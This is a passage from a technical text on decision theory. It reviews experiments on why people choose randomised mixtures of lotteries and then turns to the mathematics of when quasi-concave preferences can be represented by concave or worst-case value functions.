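Many people choose mixtures when an experimenter lets them, but some have reasons that no value function over lotteries can represent. Under expected utility, and under the betweenness theories of the previous section, a mixture is never strictly better than both its parts. An experiment can therefore test these theories by letting people mix, but finding out why they mix is harder. Someone who picks lottery A today and B tomorrow may want a mixture of the two, be indifferent between them, have made a mistake, have changed their mind, or want to avoid responsibility for the choice.

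### Three answers to the same question

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to separate these motives with 80 undergraduates at UCLA. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries, which paid tokens worth five cents each according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one part of the experiment, the same questions were repeated far apart, without warning. In another part, subjects answered each question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. The experimenters paid subjects for one round, drawn at random from the two parts. Subjects earned $19 on average for about 45 minutes.

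Because the draw is random, a subject who changes answers when a question is repeated gets a mixture of the options. Answering A twice and B once gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B if the draw lands on that question.

Ninety per cent of subjects changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did when they came in a row. Nearly all the changes came in four "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, subjects chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens, and 45 per cent switched at least once when they answered it three times in a row. No one switched when the choice was between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103.

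If people's tastes drift with their mood, they should switch between lotteries over long intervals but not within seconds. The same is true of people who misjudge which lottery is better, unless they deliberate afresh each time. Response times suggest that subjects did not deliberate afresh. The median subject took seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds at each repetition, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Only 23 per cent of subjects showed the pattern these explanations predict, switching over long intervals but never when the question was repeated in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data cannot rule out tastes that change from one second to the next.

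Indifference does not explain the pattern well either, because it should produce the most switching where the two lotteries are closest in value. When questions were repeated in a row, 38 per cent of subjects switched on the hard question with equal average payoffs, and 48 per cent switched on one whose averages differed by 7.25 tokens. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the switching and found that it depends on conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, and is not explained by difficulty or cognitive load. An agent with several utility functions would show a similar pattern, because it mixes when each lottery does well on a different utility function.

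Of the subjects who switched in a row and whose questionnaires could be classified without disagreement, 79 per cent said they had switched on purpose. Only one subject claimed to be indifferent. Most of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". This is a mistake if the aim is to raise the average payoff, because no mixture pays more on average than the better of its two lotteries. The experiments describe how people choose, and do not show that mixing is rational.

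The payment rule raises a further doubt. The draw covered 61 rounds, so a subject who does not follow expected utility could in principle treat the whole session as one large lottery and hedge across different questions. Reading the switches as mixtures of A and B therefore requires assuming that subjects considered each question by itself. A follow-up with 26 Caltech students avoids the problem because it asked a single question three times. The stakes were ten times as high, and half of the students switched.

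### Paying for a coin, or blaming it

In some rounds, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects pay one token to have a simulated coin flip choose for them. A person who is indifferent between the lotteries would lose the fee and gain nothing, as would an expected-utility maximiser whose tastes change but who always has a favourite at the moment of choice. Still, 29 per cent of subjects chose the coin at least once. The rate was 24 per cent for the hard questions and 4 per cent for questions in which one lottery was indisputably better. The 4 per cent figure is a rough estimate of how many subjects chose the coin by mistake.

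However, the fee was only five cents, and a person might pay it to avoid the decision. In *Flipping a Coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) build a theory around this motive, which they call responsibility aversion. For each option, they identify the circumstances in which another option would certainly have been better. A responsibility-averse person may prefer an option with fewer such circumstances even if its expected utility is lower. A coin flip between two options has none, because the coin could have selected whichever option turns out to be better. The coin's appeal therefore depends on which other options are available, whereas a value function V gives each lottery the same value regardless.

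Their experiments used shopping vouchers as prizes. In the first, 69 students in Berlin chose twice between a €19 Starbucks voucher and a package of a €14 Starbucks voucher and a €10 Amazon voucher. The first answer counted with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.4, and one participant in ten received a prize. Twenty-eight per cent of the students gave two different answers. In a control group of 68 who chose only once, 81 per cent took the package, while in the group that chose twice, only 64 per cent took it in their second answer. Random errors would have affected both groups alike, so some students seem to have deliberately chosen the option they liked less in the answer that was less likely to count.

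In the second experiment, 74 students chose twice between a €19 Amazon voucher and a €19 Starbucks voucher, under the same 0.6 and 0.4 rule. Another 94 students chose directly from the four possible results of those two choices, which were two certain vouchers and two lotteries. In the first group 28 per cent mixed, compared with 53 per cent in the second. Since both groups were offered the same final probabilities, no value function over lotteries can explain the difference. The 53 per cent figure is also only weak evidence of a taste for mixing, because indifferent students picking one of the four options at random would have chosen a lottery half the time.

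The third experiment deals better with indifference. Of 314 students who ranked four prizes on two lists, 40 per cent submitted different rankings. Ranking a prize first gave a 50 per cent chance of winning it on one list and a 40 per cent chance on the other. The experimenters then unexpectedly asked the 99 students who had put different prizes first to name their single favourite. The favourite matched the top prize on the 50 per cent list 56 times and on the other list 30 times, whereas indifferent students should have split about evenly. Among 194 readers of a research institute's journal who did a similar task online, only 15 per cent submitted different rankings.

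Dwenger and colleagues found the same behaviour where much more was at stake. Applicants to some German university courses had to submit several rankings of universities, any of which might determine their place. Excluding cases with a possible strategic reason, 14 per cent of applicants submitted contradictory rankings. The researchers estimate that at least a fifth of these applicants ended up at a university they liked less than one they would have got into with consistent rankings. They acknowledge that mistaken beliefs about the complicated procedure could also explain such rankings.

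Other results also suggest that the motive varies with the setting. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher in which people chose between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each for themselves and another person. About a third preferred a coin flip, compared with 6 per cent when both options were private goods, money and a mug. In another experiment, under 10 per cent took a random draw when the option read "I am not sure what to choose", although such wording should not affect how a person values a lottery.

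### Choosing the odds

A more direct method is to let people set the probabilities themselves. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, had subjects choose from straight lines of lotteries. An expected-utility maximiser chooses one end of such a line unless they are indifferent among all the lotteries on it. An agent with a strictly quasi-concave V often chooses a point in between. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, about 95 per cent of subjects mixed at least once, and about 45 per cent of all choices were mixtures, although a verification stage after each choice encouraged careful thought. Feldman and Rehbeck also found that subjects who mixed tended to vary their answers to repeated questions, which supports the view that the two methods measure the same trait.

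Agranov and Ortoleva's later *Ranges of Randomization* measured the range of sure amounts over which people choose to mix. Subjects saw a list of choices between an even chance of $20 or nothing and a sure amount that changed from row to row. In each row, they could set the probability of receiving each option. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent at only one sure amount and should choose one option outright in every other row. More than three-quarters of subjects mixed over a range of amounts, which ran on average from $5.30 to $12.

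Indifference cannot explain a range of almost $7. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the upper end of that range either, because the gamble pays $10 on average and a risk-averse person should take a sure $12 without hesitation.

### Two models of deliberate randomisation

Economists have proposed several models in which people vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva used one of these, by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, to interpret their first experiment. In this model, a person who faces a menu picks, from all mixtures of its options, the one with the highest V. The person then chooses each option as often as its probability in that mixture. V is the cautious expected utility of the previous section, the lowest certainty equivalent over a set of utility functions.

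The model allows switching in consecutive answers and rules out mixing between a lottery and one that is plainly worse. Most subjects' choices fitted both predictions. In the model, differences among the utility functions produce both mixing and the Allais paradox. Subjects who switched in consecutive answers were somewhat more likely to make Allais-type choices, with a correlation of 0.22. Risk aversion was not significantly correlated with switching in consecutive answers.

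The range from $5.30 to $12 is harder to reconcile with cautious expected utility, which never makes it strictly better to mix a lottery L with a sure amount x. There are two cases:

1. Some utility function in the set ranks L below x. It then ranks every mixture of the two below x as well, so the mixture's lowest certainty equivalent is less than x, and taking x for certain is better.
2. Every function ranks L at least as high as x. Then no function ranks the mixture above L, and L is at least as good as the mixture.

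A value function that takes the lowest expected utility across several utility functions, without converting to certainty equivalents, can value a mixture above both its parts. Let one utility function assign $0, $10 and $20 the values 0, 0.8 and 1, and let another assign them 0.3, 0.5 and 1. A sure $10 is worth 0.5, its utility under the second function. An even chance of $0 or $20 is also worth 0.5, its expected utility under the first. A half-and-half mixture of the two has expected utilities of 0.65 and 0.575, so it is worth 0.575, more than either part.

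The second model is perturbed utility, which Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki published in 2015. Here the person chooses the probability pᵢ of taking each option i so as to maximise

p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ − c(p₁) − … − c(pₙ),

where uᵢ is the utility of option i and c is a strictly convex function. The cost terms make it expensive to concentrate the probability on one option, so the whole expression is strictly concave in the choice probabilities. (Softmax choice is a special case.) Suppose c(p) = kp² and there are two options whose utilities differ by d. The person takes the better option with probability ½ + d/(4k), and takes it every time once d reaches 2k.

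Perturbed utility therefore predicts that people choose the better option more often, as they did in the voucher experiments, and that they mix less as the gap in utility grows. Agranov and Ortoleva's data do not fit the second prediction well. One of their questions offered a choice between 17 tokens for certain and an even chance of 17 or 18, a difference of half a token on average. Only 6 per cent of subjects switched over long intervals, compared with 39 per cent when the averages differed by 7.25 tokens. The model can fit this only if c changes between questions.

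The difference arises because perturbed utility is concave in the probabilities of choosing the options, regardless of what the options contain. It therefore implies that a person offered two identical lotteries should choose each half the time. If V is defined on final outcomes, every way of choosing between identical lotteries is equally good, and choosing a plainly worse option some of the time never helps.

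The two approaches also make different predictions about what happens when a menu grows. Take the agent from the first section whose two utility functions differ on X and Y but both give Z the value 0.4. When offered only X and Z, it always takes Z. If Y is added, it prefers a fair coin flip between X and Y, so its probability of taking X rises from zero to one half. Under perturbed utility with a fixed c, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The same is true when tastes vary at random, because a new option cannot turn X into someone's favourite.

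### People who dislike mixtures

Most of these experiments could not have detected mixture aversion. A person who dislikes mixtures gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, declines the coin flip, and chooses an endpoint from a line of mixtures, just as an expected-utility maximiser does. The 29 per cent of subjects who never changed their answer when a question was repeated in a row may include both kinds of people, and the roughly 55 per cent of choices in Feldman and Rehbeck's experiment that were not mixtures may also have come from both.

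A test for mixture aversion offers people a mixture M against each of its parts, A and B, in separate choices and checks whether they reject M both times. Dwenger and colleagues cite several studies that found violations of betweenness in choices between lotteries, including a 1994 study by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho. People can violate betweenness by preferring the mixture to both parts or both parts to the mixture, so a violation alone is not evidence for a concave V.

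Offering the choices in separate pairs also removes the motive to avoid responsibility, at least as Dwenger and colleagues define it. If the only options are A and a coin flip between A and B, the coin may land on A, and both options then give the same result. Because neither option is certain to turn out worse, a responsibility-averse person ranks them by expected utility.

Random error remains a problem, because an expected-utility maximiser who sometimes errs can produce apparent violations. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, show how to solve it. If two pairs of lotteries involve the same changes in probabilities, expected utility with the usual kind of noise implies the same choice frequencies in both. When M is a half-and-half mixture of A and B, moving from A to M changes the probabilities by the same amounts as moving from M to B. Expected-utility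 maximisers who make such errors should therefore choose A over M as often as they choose M over B. People who choose M over B more often than A over M are mixture-loving, and those who do so less often are mixture-averse.

The choice of questions can also make it impossible to tell whether people like or dislike mixtures. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if experimenters draw the prizes in each lottery at random from a continuous range, the answers satisfy expected utility with probability one, whatever people choose. Each question involves new amounts of money, so there is always a way to assign utilities to them that fits the answer. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, they found no violations among the 2,183 subjects who had answered at least two questions consistently, because the questions made violations impossible.

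There is some direct evidence of mixture aversion. Dwenger and colleagues mention several experiments in which people valued a lottery below its worst possible prize. Such people dislike mixing enough to prefer the worst prize for certain to a lottery that might give them a better one. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview reports early results from an experiment in which subjects who liked to randomise over gains disliked randomising over losses. If these results are confirmed, a function that is concave over all lotteries cannot describe these subjects, although one that curves differently for gains and losses might.

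The UCLA experiment also tested attitudes to uncertainty that resolves in stages. Subjects could invest tokens in a project with a 50 per cent chance of success, and 43 per cent invested less when two stages of chance produced the same 50 per cent. Every value function in this literature assumes that people treat a mixture as equivalent to its final probabilities, which these subjects did not do. Their dislike of multi-stage lotteries was not significantly correlated with switching or with using the coin.

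### How much could a concave value function explain?

People sometimes mix even when one option is plainly better. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked subjects to make each decision 20 times, with one of the 20 chosen at random for payment. A sizable fraction varied their answers in every kind of task, including bets where one answer had the higher chance of winning the same prize. Most preference-based models cannot explain mixing between such bets, since any V that rises with the chance of the prize favours the better bet every time. When subjects instead chose one at a time and learned after each choice whether it counted for payment, they mixed much less between these bets, but the change made little difference in tasks without a plainly better option. Some mixing may therefore be a mistake about probability that a change of procedure can reduce, and some may reflect a more stable taste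 for mixing.

A preference for mixtures may be uncommon. Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of mixing: convex preferences (a quasi-concave V), an inability to compare the options, and random choice. Random choice accounted for most of the mixtures, and the other two for a small proportion. This conflicts with Agranov and Ortoleva's view that most switching is deliberate, and the reasons for the disagreement are not yet clear.

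The broadest recent test of the expected-utility axioms also leaves limited room for a concave V. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave students at Berkeley and UCLA 50 budgets each to divide among three assets, each of which paid off in one of three equally likely events. They paid students for one randomly drawn decision. They measured how much they had to shrink a student's budgets to make the choices consistent with a given theory. A score of 0.95 means that shrinking them by 5 per cent was enough.

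- 63.1 per cent of students scored above 0.95 for maximising some increasing value function.
- 28.0 per cent did so when the function also had to rank a lottery higher whenever it gave better chances of more money.
- 16.1 per cent did so for expected utility.

For 85 per cent of the students, the improvement in fit from dropping the independence axiom was smaller than the inconsistency that remained. That inconsistency came from choices that violated transitivity or the preference for better chances of more money.

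The experiment limits how many people a concave V could describe better than expected utility does, although it does not measure a taste for mixtures directly, because dividing a budget among assets averages outcomes rather than probabilities. If a concave V favours better chances of more money, the choices of anyone who maximises it must meet the second standard. At the 0.95 threshold, only about 12 per cent of the students met that standard without also satisfying expected utility.

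## Which preferences can a concave function represent?

Choices can show that someone's preferences are quasi-concave, but some quasi-concave preferences have no concave representation (see the first section). The additional condition that a concave representation requires is hard to state in terms of choices.

### Weakening independence

In *Concave Utility Question*, Garrabrant looked for axioms that would do for concave functions what von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do for linear ones. He considered lotteries over finitely many outcomes and kept completeness, transitivity and continuity as the first section stated them. He replaced independence with two weaker conditions, which he calls A4 and A5:

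- A4: if A ≽ B, then pA + (1−p)B ≽ B for every p between 0 and 1.
- A5: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)B ≻ B for every p above 0 and up to 1.

A4 is quasi-concavity, written as a condition on preferences. A5 adds that if A is strictly better than B, mixing any amount of A into B gives a lottery strictly better than B. Every concave V satisfies A5 as well as A4, since V(pA + (1−p)B) ≥ pV(A) + (1−p)V(B) > V(B) whenever V(A) > V(B) and 0 < p ≤ 1.

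A5 rules out some preferences that A4 allows. Suppose someone is indifferent to the chance of X until it passes 50 per cent and then wants it as high as possible. These preferences satisfy A4 but violate A5, because X for certain is better than no chance of X, but a 30 per cent chance is not. No concave function can represent them, since a function that did would have to stay flat up to 50 per cent and then rise.

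Garrabrant first asked whether the axioms guarantee a function that is both continuous and concave. Alex Mennen gave a simple counterexample in which getting outcome x for certain is worse than every other lottery, and all the other lotteries are equally good. A 99.9999 per cent chance of x is then as good as no chance of it. The continuity axiom allows this ranking because it applies only when one lottery ranks strictly between two others, and here none does. No continuous function can represent the ranking, but the function that assigns 0 to certain x and 1 to every other lottery is concave. Garrabrant therefore dropped continuity and asked about concavity alone.

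He also tried adding an axiom that some lottery always lies strictly between two unequal ones. This excludes Mennen's example and makes A4 redundant:

1. Suppose A ≽ B but some mixture C of the two is worse than B.
2. The new axiom supplies a lottery D that is better than C and worse than B. By continuity, we can choose D on the line segment between B and C.
3. C is then a mixture of A and D. Since C is worse than D, A5 implies that A is not better than D.
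4. But A is at least as good as B, which is better than D, so we have a contradiction.

### What the axioms do guarantee

Sam Eisenstat proved that the first three axioms and A4 always yield a quasi-concave value function when there are finitely many outcomes. His proof resembles the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction:

1. Applying A4 repeatedly shows that a mixture of several lotteries is at least as good as the worst of them. Every lottery is a mixture of certain outcomes, so one of those outcomes is a worst lottery, L.
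2. A best lottery, H, also exists. Take better and better lotteries that converge to some lottery B. If B were worse than one of the lotteries they surpass, A4 would give a line segment ending at B on which every other point is better than that lottery. The value would then jump at B, which continuity along lines forbids.
3. Moving from L to H never makes things worse. If it did, some point on the segment would be worse than an earlier point. It would also be worse than H, although it is a mixture of the two, and A4 rules this out.
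4. By continuity, each lottery is exactly as good as some point on the segment. Let V be the distance of that point from L, as a fraction of the whole segment. If several points qualify, they form an interval, and its midpoint will do.

V then ranks the lotteries correctly, and A4 makes it quasi-concave. The main difference from expected utility is that H need not be a certain outcome. For the first section's half-circle, √(p(1−p)), H is the fair coin. A 20 per cent chance of X lies two-fifths of the way from Y to the coin. Eisenstat's construction therefore turns the half-circle into the tent, stretched to a height of 1.

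The restriction to finitely many outcomes matters because, on more general convex sets, there can be too many levels of preference to label with real numbers.

### A ranking that no concave function fits

The function in Eisenstat's theorem is not always concave, and Garrabrant found a ranking for which no concave function exists. Let there be two outcomes, X and Y, let p be the chance of X, and let

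V(p) = ½ − (p − ⅓)³(p − ⅔).

V rises from about 0.475 at p = 0 to a peak of about 0.501 at p = 7/12, then falls to about 0.401 at p = 1. It equals 0.5 at p = ⅓, where its slope is zero but it continues to rise afterwards, and at p = ⅔, where its slope is −1/27. Because V strictly rises and then strictly falls, the ranking satisfies A4 and A5. It also satisfies the other axioms.

V is not concave, because it becomes steeper just after ⅓. Suppose some concave function W ranks the lotteries the same way.

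1. V has the same value at ⅓ and ⅔, so W does too.
2. W rises between ⅓ and the peak. Let s be its average slope over that stretch. A concave function climbs fastest at the start, so W(⅓ + h) is at least W(⅓) + sh for any small step h.
3. Near ⅓, V rises by only about h³/3 over a step of h. Near ⅔, V changes in proportion to the step, so a step back of about 9h³ towards the peak yields the same gain. The two steps lead to equally good lotteries, which W must value equally.
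4. W therefore falls by at least sh over the last 9h³ before ⅔. With h = 0.01, that is a slope more than 1,100 times as steep as s. With h = 0.001, it is more than 110,000 times as steep.
5. A concave function that falls this steeply before ⅔ must fall at least as steeply after it. As h shrinks, the required slope grows without limit, and no finite value of W at p = 1 is low enough.

The problem is easy to see if we try to fix V. The cube root of V − ½ straightens out the flat spot at ⅓ and gives

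W(p) = −(p − ⅓)·∛(p − ⅔).

The graph of this function is vertical at p = ⅔. Its average slope is about −7.4 over the next 0.01, but only about −1.2 from there to p = 1. A concave function's slope never increases, so the repair has moved the failure of concavity to the other side of the peak.

Schummer (1998), in *A Pedagogical Example of Non-concavifiable Preferences*, credits the economist William Thomson with a single-peaked ranking in 1990 that is similar to Garrabrant's later example. Schummer extends it to preferences over bundles of two goods that have no concave representation, even though their indifference curves are smooth and strictly curved and more of either good is always better.

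### A scale that choices do not fix

Choices reveal which lotteries are equally good and which are better, and therefore the shape and order of the indifference curves. With two outcomes, a single-peaked ranking is determined by where its peak is and which lotteries on one side are as good as which on the other. Quasi-concavity depends only on this information. Concavity also depends on the relative sizes of gains, such as the gain from p = 0.3 to p = 0.4 and the gain from 0.4 to 0.5, which vary with which of the many possible sets of numbers one assigns to the curves.

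Richter and Rubinstein (2019), in *Convex preferences*, define convexity, the weaker property, using only a set of criteria that rank the options, with no mixtures or distances. If the two criteria are "further left" and "further right", the strictly convex rankings of points on a line are exactly the single-peaked ones. Stretching part of the line leaves such a ranking single-peaked, but it can change whether the ranking has a concave representation, because it changes the lengths of steps on one side of the peak relative to those on the other.

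Whether any concave representation exists still depends only on the ranking, through which lotteries match. But Garrabrant's counterexample requires comparisons of unlimited precision, which no finite experiment can make. *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets* (Kannai 2005) directly constructs concave functions for convex preferences over finitely many options. On a line, one can work down from the best lottery, making each drop in value large enough to keep the curve bending down. This procedure fails in Garrabrant's example only because infinitely many levels accumulate around 0.5. The experiments of the previous section could therefore refute quasi-concavity, but they could not show that a person's preferences are quasi-concave but not concave.

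If a preference has one concave representation, it has many, because any increasing concave function of a concave V is also concave. The tent and the half-circle give the same ranking, but a 25 per cent chance of X has half the value of the fair coin on the tent and about 87 per cent on the half-circle. Garrabrant's idea that a 50 per cent chance of what an agent wants should provide at least half the good is about these values, so we cannot test it from choices alone.

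One way to choose among these functions is to take the least concave one. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, describes it as a concave function that yields every other concave representation through a further concave rescaling. If it exists, it is unique except for its zero point and unit. For the coin example it is the tent, and for an expected-utility maximiser it is expected utility. Rockafellar concludes from this uniqueness that an agent's decisions can essentially rely on utility as a measured quantity. But the uniqueness comes from a mathematical rule for selecting a function, and a person whose satisfaction followed the half-circle would make the same choices as one whose satisfaction followed the tent.

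### When a rescaling exists

For more than seventy years before Garrabrant posed this problem, mathematicians and economists had studied when some increasing function g turns a quasi-concave V into a concave g(V). In *Least concave utility functions*, Debreu credits Bruno de Finetti with the first statement of the problem and the first answer, in 1949. Werner Fenchel worked on it in the 1950s and Yakar Kannai in the 1970s.

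For functions that are smooth enough, the second derivative explains most of what can go wrong. Along any straight line of lotteries,

(g(V))″ = g′(V)·V″ + g″(V)·(V′)².

A concave function has no positive second derivative along any line. Where V″ is positive, a sufficiently concave g can cancel it with its negative g″, provided that V′ is not zero. The same g has to work for every lottery of equal value, so −g″/g′ at each level must be at least as large as the largest V″/(V′)² at that level. In Garrabrant's example, this ratio grows without limit just after ⅓, because V′ approaches zero faster than V″ does.

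*Concavifying the Quasiconcave* (Connell and Rasmusen, 2017) gives an exact criterion for when a single-peaked function V on a line can be rescaled to be concave, without assuming that V is smooth. Once V is rescaled so that the side of the peak reaching the lower value is a straight line, the other side must have no horizontal or vertical tangents away from the peak. Garrabrant's function fails this test because straightening its falling side leaves its rising side flat at ⅓.

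The criterion also limits how much the other side's slope can fluctuate. Any further rescaling must be concave to keep the straight side from bending upwards, so the slope of the rescaling can only decrease as V rises. Whenever the other side becomes steeper on the way up to the peak, the slope of the rescaling must decrease by at least the same proportion, and it cannot increase again. If the other side's slope fluctuates infinitely often and its proportional increases add up to infinity, no rescaling can offset them all. Connell and Rasmusen construct such a function, although its slope is zero only at the peak. A function with a continuous second derivative cannot fluctuate in this way inside the interval, so on a line it is enough for V to have such a derivative and a slope that is zero only at the peak.

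With three or more outcomes, straight indifference curves create another obstacle. Fenchel gave an early example of a function with straight, non-parallel level lines and no concave rescaling, and Schummer explains a similar case with a short argument. Suppose the indifference lines would all meet at one point if extended, like spokes of a wheel. Take two points P and Q on the same line, with Q where the neighbouring lines are closer together. Let R be a point near Q on a better line.

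1. If V is concave, the midpoint between P and R gains at least half as much over Q as R does.
2. The midpoint lies where the lines are further apart, so it has crossed less than half of the gap between the two lines. In Schummer's example, it is as good as a point only a third of the way from Q to R.
3. The first third of the way therefore brings at least half the gain. Repeating the argument shows that the first ninth brings at least a quarter of the gain, and the first twenty-seventh at least an eighth.

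The average slope at Q grows by a factor of 3/2 at each step, so it has no upper limit. A concave function cannot have an infinite slope inside its domain.

This argument applies to Gul's theory of disappointment aversion. With linear utility, β = 1 and outcomes of $0, $50 and $100, the lotteries worth v dollars, for v below 50, lie on a line of slope (50 + v)/50 in the triangle. These lines all meet at one point outside the triangle. No concave function represents the preferences of Gul's agent, even though they satisfy A4. The argument does not apply to expected utility, because its lines are parallel.

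Other theories have enough structure to guarantee that quasi-concave preferences have a concave representation. By Yang's theorem, rank-dependent utility is quasi-concave only if its weighting function is concave, and a concave weighting function makes V itself concave. Wakker and Yang likewise derive concave utility from convex preferences in weighted utility models. *Conditions for Convexity of Quasiconvex Functions* shows that a quasi-convex quadratic form always has a convex rescaling. Reversing the sign, we find that the quadratic value functions of Chew, Epstein and Segal have a concave rescaling whenever they are quasi-concave. For example, the product of two positive expected utilities is not concave if both double along some line, since the product then quadruples, but its square root is concave.

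Rockafellar gives sufficient conditions that do not depend on a particular formula. His theorem concerns bundles of goods of which more is always better, and it guarantees a least concave function on any closed and bounded region where all quantities are positive. The indifference surfaces must curve everywhere, which excludes Gul's straight lines. The surfaces must also be smooth, as must the way steps in one direction match steps in another. Garrabrant's ranking violates an analogous condition, because a step of h on one side of the peak matches a step of about 9h³ on the other. Connell and Rasmusen have a similar result for twice-differentiable functions over lotteries. They require V to be strictly quasi-concave with a non-zero gradient away from its maximum, and the total bending that g must supply to be finite over any range of values strictly between the lowest and the highest.

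These conditions are mathematical, and it is difficult to see why a rational agent should satisfy them. Garrabrant doubted that any simple axioms would imply concavity. Adding one fairly simple axiom to his five does imply it, but also excludes many concave functions. This axiom, from Maccheroni's model, requires independence for mixtures with the best lottery, H. Each lottery A is as good as some mixture of H and the worst lottery, L. Call the weight on L the shortfall of A. The axiom implies that mixing A half and half with H halves its shortfall, so H provides a scale for measuring shortfalls.

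Suppose A has a shortfall of 0.8 and B a shortfall of 0.4.

1. Mix A half and half with H. The result, A′, has a shortfall of 0.4, the same as B.
2. Now mix A′ and B, with weight ⅔ on A′. By A4, the shortfall is at most 0.4.
3. This mixture contains A, B and H in equal parts, so it is also a mixture of ½A + ½B, with weight ⅔, and H. Its shortfall is therefore ⅔ of the shortfall of ½A + ½B.
4. Hence ½A + ½B has a shortfall of at most 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4.

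The same steps work for any shortfalls and weights, so V = 1 − shortfall is concave. Garrabrant's ranking breaks the axiom. Under this ranking, chances of ⅓ and ⅔ are equally good, but if each moves halfway towards 7/12, the best chance, the second becomes better than the first.

The axiom is strong. Worst-case functions that satisfy it cannot produce the Allais choices, as shown in the section on risk aversion. An agent that violates the axiom may still have a concave value function. Cerreia-Vioglio's worst-case formula for quasi-concave preferences in general does not require the axiom.

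## Is every concave value function a worst case over utility functions?

Nearly every concave value function is. With finitely many outcomes, a concave value function is a worst case over some set of utility functions if and only if it is continuous. But for some lotteries no function in the set is the worst one, a problem that two published theorems do not account for. Very different sets can also represent the same preferences, so it is not obvious what the functions in the set mean.

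### Planes resting on a dome

If the triangle of lotteries lies flat on a table, V(A) can be drawn as the height of a surface above each lottery A. When V is concave, the surface is a dome, and a flat board can rest on it so that the two touch above A.

1. The board's height is linear in the probabilities. If its heights above the three corners are u(x₁), u(x₂) and u(x₃), its height above any lottery is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + p₃u(x₃). This is the lottery's expected utility, so every plane over the triangle corresponds to a utility function.
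2. A dome never rises through a board that rests on it. Expected utility under u is therefore at least V everywhere, and it equals V at A.
3. Repeat this for every lottery and collect the utility functions. At each lottery, none of them gives a value below V and at least one gives exactly V. The lowest expected utility over the collection is therefore V.

With two outcomes, X and Y, the value function V is a curve in p, the chance of X, and the expected utility under any utility function is a straight line. For example, the half-circle V(p) = √(p(1−p)) has height 0.4 and slope 0.75 at p = 0.2. The tangent there has height 0.25 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, which gives the utility function u(Y) = 0.25, u(X) = 1. Under this utility function, a 20 per cent chance of X is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, the same as under V. A fair coin is worth 0.625, more than its value of 0.5 under V.

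With finitely many outcomes, such a plane exists at every lottery that gives every outcome a positive probability. *Uncertainty functionals revisited* (2026) uses this standard fact in its proofs. The plane may not exist at lotteries on the edges or corners of the triangle.

### Local utility

Economists were already using these tangent planes for another purpose. By the early 1980s, experiments had cast doubt on independence, and so on the large literature that relied on expected utility. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that the main tools of that literature work without independence as long as the value function is smooth in the probabilities. Because a smooth surface is nearly flat close up, the agent ranks small changes near a lottery A as an expected-utility maximiser would, using the utility function of the tangent plane at A. Machina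 calls this function the local utility at A. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, points out that it can change when the risk changes by a large amount.

The mean–variance agent from the section on risk aversion is a good example. If a lottery has average payoff m, the local utility there is

u(x) = x − λ(x − m)².

This function rises with x up to m + 1/(2λ) and falls after that. With λ = 0.005, the local utility at a coin flip between $0 and $500 starts to fall at $350. Raising the top prize from $500 to $501 therefore lowers the lottery's value from −62.5 to about −63.3. This is why such an agent can rank a gamble below its worst outcome.

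Properties that hold for every local utility carry over to V, because one can move from lottery A to lottery B in many small steps and check each step with the local utility at that point. If all the local utilities increase with money, the agent prefers better chances of more money. If they are all concave in money, the agent is risk-averse. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) uses this method for preferences whose local utilities equal u(y) minus a multiple of the distance between y and a reference outcome.

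For a convex V, like this one, the tangent planes lie below the surface and V is the highest of them. For a concave V they lie above it, so each local utility is also an upper bound on V. The gambler who values lotteries by E(x) + λ·Var(x) has a concave V, with local utilities x + λ(x − m)². The average squared distance from m is smallest when m is the lottery's own mean, so

E(x) + λ·Var(x) = the lowest value of E[x + λ(x − m)²] over all numbers m.

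This gambler likes spread but is formally a worst-case agent. Every utility function in the set is convex in money, so the gambler is pessimistic only about which risk-loving function applies.

### From preferences to sets, and from functions to sets

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, used the duality to build a theory of choice. His agent's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and quasi-concave, and they satisfy independence for mixtures with a best outcome. The previous section showed that such preferences have a concave value function. Maccheroni's theorem states that they also have the form

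V(L) = the minimum of E[u(x)] over a set of utility functions u.

He interprets this as a conservative person who is unsure how good the outcomes are and acts on the worst evaluation. All the functions that matter give the best outcome H the same value. This is because V is linear along the line from H through any lottery A inside the triangle to the opposite edge. A plane that touches V partway along this line and never goes below V must equal V on the whole line, including at H.

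Diffractor proved a more general theorem in 2023, which starts from functions and needs no axioms about preferences. It pairs every concave, upper-semicontinuous V with exactly one closed, convex, upward-complete set of continuous utility functions. Upper semicontinuity means that if a sequence of lotteries, each worth at least v, converges, then its limit is worth at least v too, so V can jump up at the limit but not down. Upward-complete means that if u is in the set, so is every continuous function that is nowhere below u. Diffractor calls such a V, or equivalently its set, an infrafunction.

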